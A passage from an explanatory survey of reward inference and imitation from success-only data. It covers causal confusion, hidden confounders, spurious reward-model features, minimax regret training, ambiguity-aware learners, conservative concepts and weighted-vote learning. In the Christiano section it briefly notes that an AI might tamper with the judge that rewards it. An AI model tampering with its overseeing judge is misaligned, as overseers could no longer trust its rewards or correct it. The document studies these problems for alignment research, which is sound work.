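A learner can also mistake what caused the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person's actions from camera images. The images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network, with the dashboard masked out of its images, has to rely on the view of the road and drives well.

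Suppose a driver brakes five times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the brake light is on in a frame only if the driver braked in the previous one. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. That is 10 mistakes, or 99% accuracy, and the rule would do equally well on held-out recordings. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

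De Haan and colleagues tested this in five games and control tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. The networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving-simulator experiment in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the previous action as a widespread cue of this kind, which arises whenever a learner receives a history of observations.

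These networks copied actions rather than inferring a reward, but a reward learner can make the same mistake. If the state includes the light and the reward scores each action by how often the demonstrator takes it in that state, braking will score highly when the light is on.

### Causes the learner cannot see

In the braking example, the pedestrian was visible, but the network relied on the wrong feature. The problem is harder if the demonstrator reacts to something the recordings leave out. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to the horns of surrounding cars, while the learner has only visual data. The horn is part of a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded influence on both the demonstrator's action and the result.

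Suppose a horn sounds half the time in scenes that look identical, and the driver correctly brakes when it sounds and drives on when it does not. A learner that cannot hear the horn sees the driver brake in half of these scenes. If it brakes at random at the same rate, it does the right thing only half the time. If it infers a reward and assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational, it concludes that braking and driving on are equally good. And if horns are more common on wet roads, it will conclude that the driver prefers to brake in the wet. More recordings only make it surer of these conclusions.

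*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when a learner can match the demonstrator's results even though it can't see some of the causes involved. The paper represents the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Results are *imitable* if the diagram and the recordings let the learner find a policy that relies only on what it can see and produces the same distribution of results. Copying the demonstrator is safe if the learner sees everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's action.

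A weaker condition is often sufficient. Once the arrows leading out of the action are deleted, some set of visible variables must block every remaining connection between the action and the result. The learner can then copy how often the demonstrator takes each action for each combination of those variables. For example, a driver may choose between two equally fast lanes according to the song on the radio. The learner cannot hear the song, but the song is connected to the journey time only through the choice of lane, so copying the lane percentages works. The horn is different because the cars that cause the honking also affect whether driving on is safe.

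*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) describes this criterion as necessary and sufficient, although particular data sometimes allow imitation where the diagram alone does not. Someone has to supply the diagram, and recordings generally cannot show that it omits a hidden cause. A learner may also be able to imitate the driver without being able to identify the driver's reward.

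*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake light as a special case of hidden confounding, in which the hazard causes both the braking and the light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent examples, such as robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. As of November 2026, nobody had a general fix. Each case had needed its own fix or the more laborious approach of repeatedly asking the demonstrator what to do, and nobody had shown that a fix for one case works for another.

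### Changing one feature and watching the score

The most direct way to find out what a reward model relies on is to change one feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. When they replaced only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one, a standard reward model lowered the score in just 65.0% of cases. When they replaced a wrong final answer with the correct one, the model raised the score in 63.7%.

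This test requires changing the feature alone and knowing how the score should respond, and neither is trivial here. Inserting the correct answer at the end of a faulty solution leaves the faulty reasoning in place, so a reward model that scores the soundness of the reasoning could reasonably give it no higher score. Expecting the score to rise assumes that the final answer is what matters, which is a decision about the goal.

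De Haan and colleagues use interventions to correct a policy as well as to test it. If a situation has n features, there are 2ⁿ sets of them that might cause the demonstrator's actions. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, by hiding the other features from it, and then search for the set that works best. One way to search is to let the network act using different sets and compare the total rewards. On a simulated hopping robot, this took tens of attempts, compared with about 1,500 for adversarial imitation to reach similar performance. But this search requires the total reward for each attempt, which a trainer with only successful examples does not have.

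Their alternative is to ask the expert what to do in selected situations. This worked in the two simpler control tasks but not in the Atari games. Both approaches also need the features to be separate already. Results got worse when the researchers mixed one task's features so that each input combined relevant and irrelevant information.

### Breaking the correlation or removing the feature

A held-out test set can expose a spurious feature if it separates that feature from success, as the levels with randomly placed coins do. To build such a test, the trainer must suspect the right feature and know which behaviour counts as success when the two separate.

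To measure the effect of a known spurious feature, Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in their training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. On dialogue questions from the same source as the training data, a standard reward model ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on unaltered data. The drop shows that the model had learned to rely on the phrase, but this method can't detect reliance on features that nobody thought to test.

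If the trainer already knows a feature is irrelevant, removing it from the input is simpler. When Tien and colleagues removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles, the agents performed drastically better. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of features removed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted these gains poorly, and in some experiments it rose while the agents got worse.

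Removing features has limits. The discriminator in the lifting task used the positions of the blue and green blocks, but it needed the position of the red cube, and all three came from the same camera image. A trainer can also remove a feature that matters. For example, someone who has only seen coins at the end of a level might hide the coin and keep the position.

### Disagreement between models

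Reward models that fit the same successes may score new situations differently, and a trainer can look for these differences without knowing the spurious feature in advance. In the game, a model that learned to reward reaching the coin and one that learned to reward reaching the end will give different scores when the player stops at a coin halfway to the end.

Chen and colleagues use a reward model with a probability distribution over its weights, so each set of weights drawn from the distribution gives a candidate reward. Their algorithm selects for comparison the recordings whose ranking would most reduce the uncertainty. On the lava task, this raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65, and on five of the six tasks it had the highest average of the four methods they tested. They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and they kept the noise in the comparison answers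 low.

Disagreement between models can show where the data leave the goal open, but someone still has to decide which model is right, for example by labelling the cases where the models differ. The method can also miss a mistake that all the models share. If every network relies on colour rather than shape, they will all choose the yellow gem, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

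### Training on levels with high regret

Training may already include cases that separate the true goal from a substitute, but these may be too rare to affect what the agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue a substitute goal as well as possible and still fall well short under the true one.

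Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese and nothing otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses 0.9 on average in the remaining level, so its average loss over all the levels is 0.0009. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop while the mouse is still heading for the corner every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent pursuing a substitute goal can pass as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish it from the real goal is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

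In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent tries to keep that regret low. If the mouse heads for the corner, the adversary picks only levels with the cheese elsewhere. The regret is then 0.9, far above the tolerance of 0.01, so the mouse has to keep learning. An agent trained to within a tolerance of ε by this standard is provably within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels.

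The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, but practical ones have to find the distinguishing levels and estimate the regret. The researchers tested several in three maze games. With ordinary training, the agent learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The best adversary, which could calculate the highest possible return in each level exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But in a game with keys and chests, an adversary that had to estimate the highest return from experience did worse than ordinary training.

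The method also assumes, as the paper states, that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. A trainer with only examples of success lacks such a reward. If a reward model has learned "corner" from pictures of success, the regret computed from it is zero for a mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the cheese. Minimax regret training can therefore stop an agent from learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it cannot correct a reward that the trainer inferred wrongly.

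### Separating relevant and irrelevant factors

Most of these methods need someone to name the suspect feature. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this with a reward model called CausalRM. Normally, a language model turns a question and answer into one long list of numbers, and the reward model computes a score from it. CausalRM converts this list into two shorter ones and computes the score from only one of them. A second scorer tries to predict people's preferences from the other list, while training changes that list to make this impossible. Another component has to reconstruct the original list from both, so information about things like length must be kept, and the list that doesn't affect the score can hold it.

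The researchers trained CausalRM on preference pairs, not on successes alone. When they changed a correct final answer to a wrong one, CausalRM gave the response a lower score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. The misleading opening phrase reduced CausalRM's accuracy on dialogue from the training source by 1.7 points and the standard model's by 11.4. On mathematics, CausalRM correctly judged 85.6% of pairs from new sources, compared with 83.2% and 83.6% for two methods designed to ignore length.

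These are good results, but the design's only test of whether information is relevant is whether it helps predict people's choices. If preferred answers had been longer in every training pair, length would predict the choices perfectly, and nothing in the training objective would keep it out of the score.

The paper also proves that a learner can recover the relevant factors under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments that differ only in their irrelevant factors, and the reward must depend on the relevant factors in the same way in all of them. The theorem then requires three things:

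- The environments vary enough. Any set of cases that depends partly on irrelevant factors must be more common in one environment than in another.
- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The representation contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the true relevant factors contain nothing superfluous.

The representation depends only on the relevant factors. If it depended on an irrelevant one, variation between environments would change its distribution, which the second condition forbids. It also cannot merge two values of the relevant factors, because a coarser description would then still predict the reward, and the relevant factors would have included superfluous information. The representation is therefore a one-to-one re-encoding of the relevant factors.

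In CoinRun, the first condition fails if the coin lies at the right-hand end in every environment. The second fails if players reach the coin more often in easy levels than in hard ones, because even a perfect representation of "coin reached" then has a different distribution in each. CausalRM's training objective does not use environment labels or enforce the second condition, so the theorem describes when a representation would be correct but does not guarantee that CausalRM finds it.

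The third condition is the hardest to check with positive-only data. Every recorded outcome is a success, so the observed reward is always 1, and even a representation that contains no information predicts it perfectly.

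## Noticing ambiguity, asking about it and staying close to the examples

When several goals fit the same successes, a system can still work out where those goals differ. The recordings from the video game never show a player who takes the coin and stops halfway, but a system that considers both "coin" and "end" can tell that this ending would satisfy only the first. It can then ask the operator about that ending, or produce only outcomes that satisfy every remaining goal.

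### The tank story

Researchers often illustrate the need to ask with a story about a neural network. In Soares's version, someone photographs empty woods on a sunny day and woods with hidden tanks on a cloudy day. A network learns to separate the two sets and does well on photographs held back from training, but it fails on new ones because it has learned to measure brightness.

The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which disagree about the decade, the country, the weather and whether the learner was a neural network at all. Soares cites a 1992 article for the story. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) cites the same article, but in its version the network has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The story likely began with a talk in the early 1960s, after which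 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-detecting network was only responding to brightness. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Preliminary work on a real US Army project from those years even describes a step that removes overall brightness from the images.

The story is still useful as a thought experiment. Taylor and colleagues use it to explain *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means detecting that the training data leave the classification of a new case open, and asking about it. In their version, every Soviet tank appears in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. The network should detect that it has no examples of the other combinations and request one. A single labelled picture of an American tank in sunshine would rule out brightness as the basis for classification. Taylor and colleagues point out that neural networks do not detect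 such gaps by default, because they are often overconfident. A classifier that tracks its uncertainty can do so, but only if someone has included a variable for how much brightness matters.

### Saying "I don't know"

In the game, eight success rules fit the recordings, and they differ only on the three endings that the recordings never show. The operator's answer about any one of these endings eliminates four of the rules.

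| Ending the system asks about | Operator's answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 8 |
| Coin, but not the right-hand end | Success | 4 |
| Right-hand end, but no coin | Failure | 2 |
| Neither | Failure | 1 |

With more features, the number of questions needed depends on which goals the system allows for. If ten features accompany every success and any rule is possible, there are 1,023 unseen combinations to ask about. If the goal can only be a list of features that must all be present, ten questions are enough, one for each feature, about an outcome that lacks only that feature.

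A system in use cannot always choose its cases. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study a learner that receives cases one at a time, in an order that an opponent may choose. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then learns the correct answer. Its predictions must be right, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

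A learner with a finite list of candidates can meet this standard if it gets accurate answers. For each new case, it checks what the remaining candidates predict, and if they all agree, it outputs that prediction. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and removes every candidate that the answer it then receives contradicts. Each "I don't know" removes at least one candidate but never the true one, so a learner that starts with N candidates outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

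Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The owner can therefore learn to predict fights after saying "I don't know" at most 89 times.

For the eight rules in the game, the limit is seven questions, although three are enough because each answer halves the list. But some lists shrink by only one candidate at a time. In the earlier example where the operator prohibits at most one of a million outcomes, each "yes" removes a single candidate, so an operator with no prohibitions has to answer a million questions.

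A learner that is allowed a few mistakes can ask far fewer questions. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), an earlier algorithm that is allowed k mistakes says "I don't know" at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million candidates, allowing one mistake reduces the limit from 999,999 to 2,000, and allowing two reduces it to 300. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mistake. When there is a single prohibition, a learner that assumes everything is acceptable never has to ask about it and is wrong only once, but that error is the one the operator wanted to prevent. For similar reasons, Taylor and colleagues do not think it is enough to guarantee that a system is right 95% of the time.

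The method can also handle some infinite lists. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a traveller pays for each stretch of road according to three features with unknown weights. The traveller takes one route, pays 13 in total, and finds that weights of 1, 1 and 1 explain every payment. Those weights predict a cost of 14 for another route, so the traveller never tries it, although it costs 12. A learner that "knows what it knows" notices that the payments so far don't determine the cost of one stretch on the other route, so it tries that route. With d features and exact payments, the learner can meet at most d stretches whose cost it can't work out from earlier payments.

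### When the true goal is not on the list

These guarantees require the true goal to be among the candidates. Say the learner in the game considers only "coin", "end" and "both", while the operator would accept either the coin or the end. The learner asks about a player who takes the coin and stops. The operator answers "success", which leaves only "coin". From then on the learner confidently rejects players who reach the end without the coin. The error is never corrected, because the learner gets answers only when its candidates disagree. Taylor and colleagues mention an extension that tolerates some missing goals, but the number of answers it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the candidates are simple weighted sums.

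The guarantees also don't cover the computing resources required. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that storing every remaining candidate can take an exponential amount of memory. As of 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient methods only for simple cases, such as short lists and weighted sums of a few features, and a reward model that is a large neural network is neither of these.

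### Which question comes first

Even a system that finds every ambiguity may ask about unimportant ones first. Soares imagines a machine that has learned from examples of happy people and spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the people need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. The examples don't show whether wind or brains matter, so they give the machine no reason to ask about brains first.

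Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer does not solve this. The Arbital page *Reliable prediction* warns that this strategy can produce "weird" questions that tell the learner little. A partial remedy is to ask only about cases drawn from a realistic model of the questions that come up. The drawback for reward inference is that the important cases may be unrealistic by past standards. A model of ordinary scenes would rarely generate a crowd of tiny animatronic figures, so the system would not ask about them before it could build them.

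Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or using the system's own model of people to work out which questions matter. Language models now make the second idea practical. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses one to choose questions for a robot that learns from demonstrations. In the paper's example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

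Their model formalizes this ambiguity by giving each feature a weight θ, for how much the person cares about it, and a reliability β, for how consistently the person acts on it. Only the product βθ affects the demonstrations, so if β is zero, any value of θ fits them equally well.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. It judges the variation by comparing it with simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore the feature. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the ambiguous feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it combines the two sets, it gives the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations and less in the old ones.

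In simulation, these requests generally improved the learned reward faster than requests about random features. Merker and colleagues also tested them with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot asked for more demonstrations in one of three ways: without explanation, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the trajectories selected using the learned reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst trajectories.

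| How the robot asked | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature gave significantly better rewards, but the differences in workload and preference were not significant. The improvement also depended on the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that people gave after hearing the feature's name changed the reward by −0.017, much like the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. So a large part of the benefit came from the assumption about what the person had been attending to, which was justified only after the robot had named the feature.

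The user study did not test whether the robot could find the right feature, because the researchers always supplied it. They had also told everyone in advance that all four features mattered. The search for variation would miss the problem in CoinRun, because the player's final position hardly varied and so would look like something the player cared about. The language model would also miss unusual concerns, so an operator who had one about forks would never be asked about them.

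### Keeping several readings of the goal

Most training methods return a single reward model, even when the data support several. Armstrong has proposed an alternative called *concept extrapolation*. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define it in *Concept Extrapolation* as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. It is meant to address *model splintering*, when features or concepts shift as the world changes, so that a goal defined in terms of them no longer has a clear meaning.

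In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Filan, Armstrong describes an AI trained on pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". Later the AI becomes able to change the text, so it can put "happy" on a frowning face. It should then notice that the expression and the text don't always match, and generate one candidate reward based on each. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, built an image benchmark around this idea. Its announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, presents the benchmark as a measure of how well image classifiers avoid learning the wrong goal.

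There are usually far more than two candidates. Armstrong gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, where the training set contains only zero above zero and one above one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also separates the two classes, so there are hundreds of possible readings. Unlabelled images can show which readings matter. If the images include a zero above a one, the system needs separate readings for the top and bottom digits. If they include digits whose left and right halves don't match, it needs different readings.

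Two methods put this into practice by training models to differ. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), the models fit the same labelled data but behave differently on unlabelled data, and a little extra information then determines which one to use. The researchers tested this on image and text collections they had altered so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label perfectly, such as by having every labelled waterbird appear in front of water. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that ordinary training in such cases finds only the simplest feature, while training for disagreement leads models to use others. This helps when independently trained models would all make the same mistake.

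This approach also depends on the right goal being among the candidates, and Armstrong is optimistic that it will be among the first few. For an AI trained on videos of happy people, the best-fitting goal is to produce more such videos. But a system with a good model of the world should also easily find "actual people being happy", since this fits the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong calls this a strong belief but says, "I have not proven this result." No known theorem shows that the approach must work or that it must fail.

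### Burritos and the smallest simple concept

While a system is unsure which interpretation of the examples is right, it can restrict itself to outcomes that all the remaining interpretations accept. Taylor and colleagues suggest this as one definition of a *conservative concept*. Their co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, develops the idea in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. The aim is a simple rule that covers the known successes and as little else as possible.

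Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers with billions of digits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is almost as simple and includes only nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" includes seven. The narrowest rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", is not simple, and it excludes every other number.

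Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The trainer shows it five burritos and five other objects. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it has no reason to exclude a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, because none of the five other objects was a poisoned burrito. If the trainer adds one as a bad example, the AI might use ricin instead, and after that, radioactive iodine. A conservative rule could exclude all of these, because none of the five good burritos contained any of them. The trainer would only need to supply good examples and wouldn't have to think of every way a burrito can be unsafe.

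This is why the idea suits positive-only data. It differs from an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, which is how a commenter on the page suggests summarising it. The penalty applies only to errors on the training data. If the data contain no poisoned burritos, a classifier isn't penalised for accepting them, however heavy the penalty is.

The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves, not to pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look like a safe one. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* describes the same problem for an AI that should fetch a real strawberry, not a plastic one. The rule also depends on how the system describes the world. If its description of a burrito leaves out whether it contains ricin, even the most conservative rule it can express will not exclude burritos with ricin.

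Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how people usually make burritos, even if it could assemble one with nanomachines. But a powerful search may find something dangerous inside a conservative boundary. For instance, a rule that keeps each property within the range seen in the examples allows an object with every property at its limit, even if no example had that combination.

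### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that conservative concepts need separate work. Replying to the burrito example, Christiano (2016) distinguishes two situations. In the first, the trainer hopes that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases in the intended way, which Christiano feels "hopeless" about. In the second, there is a judge, a process that people can actually run and that decides, given enough time, whether an object is a burrito. The AI only has to avoid mistakes about the judge's verdicts. Christiano argues that if the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI rewarded by the judge can learn it and make only definite burritos, because that earns a high reward.

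Yudkowsky objects that this seems to require a judge that the AI cannot tamper with and that recognises poisons its builders had never heard of. Building such a judge looks much harder to him than generalising cautiously from a few burritos. Christiano replies that the difficulty depends on how much more powerful than the AI the judge has to be. If the judge examines only 1% of the burritos, it can spend 50 times as much computation on each as the AI did and increase total computation by only half. Christiano thinks such an advantage is probably enough with the right strategy, but calls finding that strategy the biggest open problem for the approach.

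The disagreement about judges doesn't matter for a trainer who has only successes, because a trainer with a judge can get failures labelled, and the data are then no longer positive-only. Without a judge, the trainer is in the situation Christiano considers hopeless, and a cautious boundary is one of the few precautions available.

### Valid successes that the system refuses

A cautious system refuses some good outcomes as well as bad ones. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that has seen scans of 10,000 screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make absurdly tiny ones because they are cheap. If its concept is as narrow as possible, it cannot make any screwdriver, because it cannot copy one of the 10,000 as precisely as the scan recorded it. They say it is unclear what a reasonable concept between these extremes would be, or whether "conservative" is a natural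 category at all.

A system that stays close to its examples can reject many more good options as it measures more properties. Suppose it measures several independent properties of a burrito, such as weight and saltiness, and accepts a new burrito only if each property lies within the range of the examples. If the new burrito comes from the same source as the n examples, the chance that it passes on any one property is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With five examples, this chance is 2/3, so a system that measures ten properties accepts only about 1.7% of good burritos. With 100 examples, it accepts 82% if it measures ten properties, but almost none if it measures 1,000.

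This may not matter if the system only has to make one burrito that passes. It matters much more for a reward model, which would give no reward to a good but novel solution. In the game, the most cautious rule is to reach both the coin and the right-hand end. A player following this rule satisfies an operator who wants only the coin, but gives up on any level where it can't reach both.

Asking can reduce these losses. Arbital suggests that a system flag the unusual steps in its plans and let the user check them before it acts. If the goal has a simple form, a few corrections may be enough. Suppose every success in the examples shares 20 features, and the goal requires some of them. The system begins by requiring all 20. Each time the operator points out that the system has refused a success, the system drops the requirements that this outcome did not meet. Every correction removes at least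 one requirement, so there can be at most 20 corrections, and the system never accepts a failure. But Li and colleagues show that, on the same kind of problem, a learner that must say "I don't know" whenever it might wrongly refuse a success may have to say it exponentially many times.

The method depends on the goal having this form. An operator who wants the player either to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end will correct the system for refusing a player who only got the coin, and then for refusing one who only reached the end. After these two truthful corrections, the system has no requirements left, so it accepts a player who did neither.

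## Matching the demonstrator without knowing the reward

A system that only has to act well does not always need to know which goal is right. In the three-room house, every kitchen value strictly between −9 and 1 led to the same behaviour, so the learner could pick any of them. Joshi and colleagues show something similar for questions with many correct answers, where the learner has to answer new questions about as well as the demonstrator.

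Let V(π) be the share of questions that policy π answers correctly. The learner needs a policy π̂ with

V(π̂) ≥ V(demonstrator) − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance such as 0.01. It doesn't need to find the reward or to reproduce the demonstrator's habits.

Reproducing those habits can be impossible even when the task is trivial. Suppose every question has two answers and both are correct, so any policy scores 100% without training. The demonstrator arbitrarily picks one answer to each question. With 2,000 questions and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner has no demonstration for at least half of the questions and can only guess the demonstrator's answers to those.

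### Restricting the demonstrator or restricting the reward

To generalise to new questions, a learner must restrict what it considers possible. One common approach is to assume that the demonstrator's policy is on a known list Π. The learner then picks a policy from the list by maximum likelihood, the principle behind supervised fine-tuning. If the demonstrator is on the list and always correct, the error rate after m demonstrations shrinks in proportion to log|Π|/m. But for mathematics, this approach requires modelling how particular students write out their solutions, when the developer only cares about what makes a solution correct.

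Joshi and colleagues instead assume a small reward class and let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way. A single reward is then compatible with many demonstrators. If a question has 11 correct answers, a demonstrator could pick at random from any of 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 non-empty sets of those answers. Over 100 such questions, that makes about 10³³¹ possible demonstrators for one reward.

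Converting a list of demonstrators into a list of rewards is much easier than the reverse. For each demonstrator, we can define a reward that gives 1 to every answer that demonstrator might give and 0 to the rest. If the demonstrator is always correct, a policy that does well under this artificial reward also does well under the true one. The list of rewards is no longer than the list of demonstrators, so with optimal demonstrators, any guarantee for small reward classes also covers small demonstrator classes, but not the other way round.

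### Two failures of maximum likelihood

Suppose the only possible answers are 0 and 1, and the reward class has two members, "only 0 is correct" and "0 and 1 are both correct". The first is the true reward, so the demonstrator always answers 0. Both candidates fit the demonstrations, no matter how many we collect.

A maximum-likelihood learner that considers every demonstrator compatible with either reward will copy the answer 0 on the questions it has seen. Its answers to the other questions don't affect the likelihood, so it may answer 1 on all of them. With 100 demonstrations drawn from 10,000 equally common questions, it could be right on only 1% of the questions. This is a worst case, and a learner that answers 0 everywhere is also possible, but maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish between the two.

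One could break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the correct answers. This is the size principle again, and it correctly favours "only 0 is correct". But it fails in another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, which has a single question. The true reward accepts 11 answers and a false reward accepts 10. The only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. Each demonstration has probability 1/10 under the false reward and 1/11 under the true one, so after 100 demonstrations the false reward is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as likely. The learner picks it, answers uniformly from its 10 answers, and is right one time in ten, whereas repeating the demonstrator's answer would have been right every time.

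Joshi and colleagues prove a weak guarantee for this version of maximum likelihood. With enough demonstrations, it gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on nearly every question, where κ is the largest number of correct answers that any candidate allows. For essays, κ grows exponentially with length, so the guaranteed probability is very small.

These constructed cases show that a small reward class alone does not guarantee that fine-tuning works, though it may still work on real data.

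### Why a simple vote is slow

In both examples, some answer is correct under every remaining candidate, and the learner could find it by majority vote. For each new question, the learner gives the answer that the most remaining candidates accept. After seeing the demonstration, it removes every candidate that rejects the answer shown.

If some answer suits all the remaining candidates, the vote picks such an answer, which is correct. Otherwise, the demonstration rules out at least one candidate. With 1,024 candidates, the learner therefore makes at most 1,023 mistakes.

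When each question has only one correct answer, this rule makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake removes every candidate that counted the wrong answer as correct, which is at least half of the remaining candidates. When a question has several correct answers, some of those candidates may also count the demonstrated answer as correct, so they are not removed.

Joshi and colleagues construct a class where this happens on every question. In a version with 1,024 candidates and 511 questions, the true reward accepts only the answer 1 on every question. The other 1,023 candidates always accept 0. They also accept 1, except that a different pair of them rejects it on each question. On the first question, 0 gets 1,023 votes and 1 gets 1,022, so the learner answers 0. The demonstrator then shows 1, which removes only the pair that rejected it. 0 wins by one vote again on each later question,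 so the learner makes 511 mistakes in a row.

### The weighted vote

Joshi and colleagues' remedy is to give each candidate a weight, starting at 1, and to repeat these steps:

1. For the new question, add up the weights of the candidates that accept each possible answer, and give the answer with the highest total.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer.
3. Set the weight of every candidate that rejects the demonstrator's answer to zero.
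4. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.
5. Leave the weights of candidates that accept both answers unchanged.

The learner never receives feedback on whether its answer was correct. If it outputs 0 and the demonstrator outputs 1, both answers may be correct, but the learner still doubles the weights in step 4.

The table shows the first four questions from the previous example.

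| Question | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Learner's answer | True reward's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,022 | 0 (wrong) | 2 |
| 2 | 1,021 | 1,021 | 0 (wrong, after a tie) | 4 |
| 3 | 1,019 | 1,021 | 1 (right) | 4 |
| 4 | 1,017 | 1,019 | 1 (right) | 4 |

From the third question on, the true reward's weight of 4 outweighs the pair that rejects 1, so the learner makes no more mistakes. It makes 2 mistakes in total instead of 511.

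The general bound has a short proof. Let A be the total weight of the candidates that accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's, B the weight of those that accept the learner's but not the demonstrator's, and C the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the highest total weight, so B + C ≥ A + C, and B ≥ A. Step 3 removes at least B from the overall weight and step 4 adds A, so the overall weight never rises above its starting value, the number of candidates.

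The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never becomes zero. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward accepts the demonstrator's answer and rejects the learner's, so its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the total weight of all the candidates. With 1,024 candidates, that total is at most 1,024, so M is at most 10. In general, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidates.

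This argument does not depend on which reward is the true one. The same bound holds simultaneously for every candidate that fits all the demonstrations, so the learner can hedge between them without choosing one. After all 511 questions in the example, two candidates are left, "only 1 is correct" and "0 and 1 are both correct". More demonstrations of the answer 1 cannot distinguish them, but the learner answers 1, which is correct under both.

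### How many demonstrations are enough?

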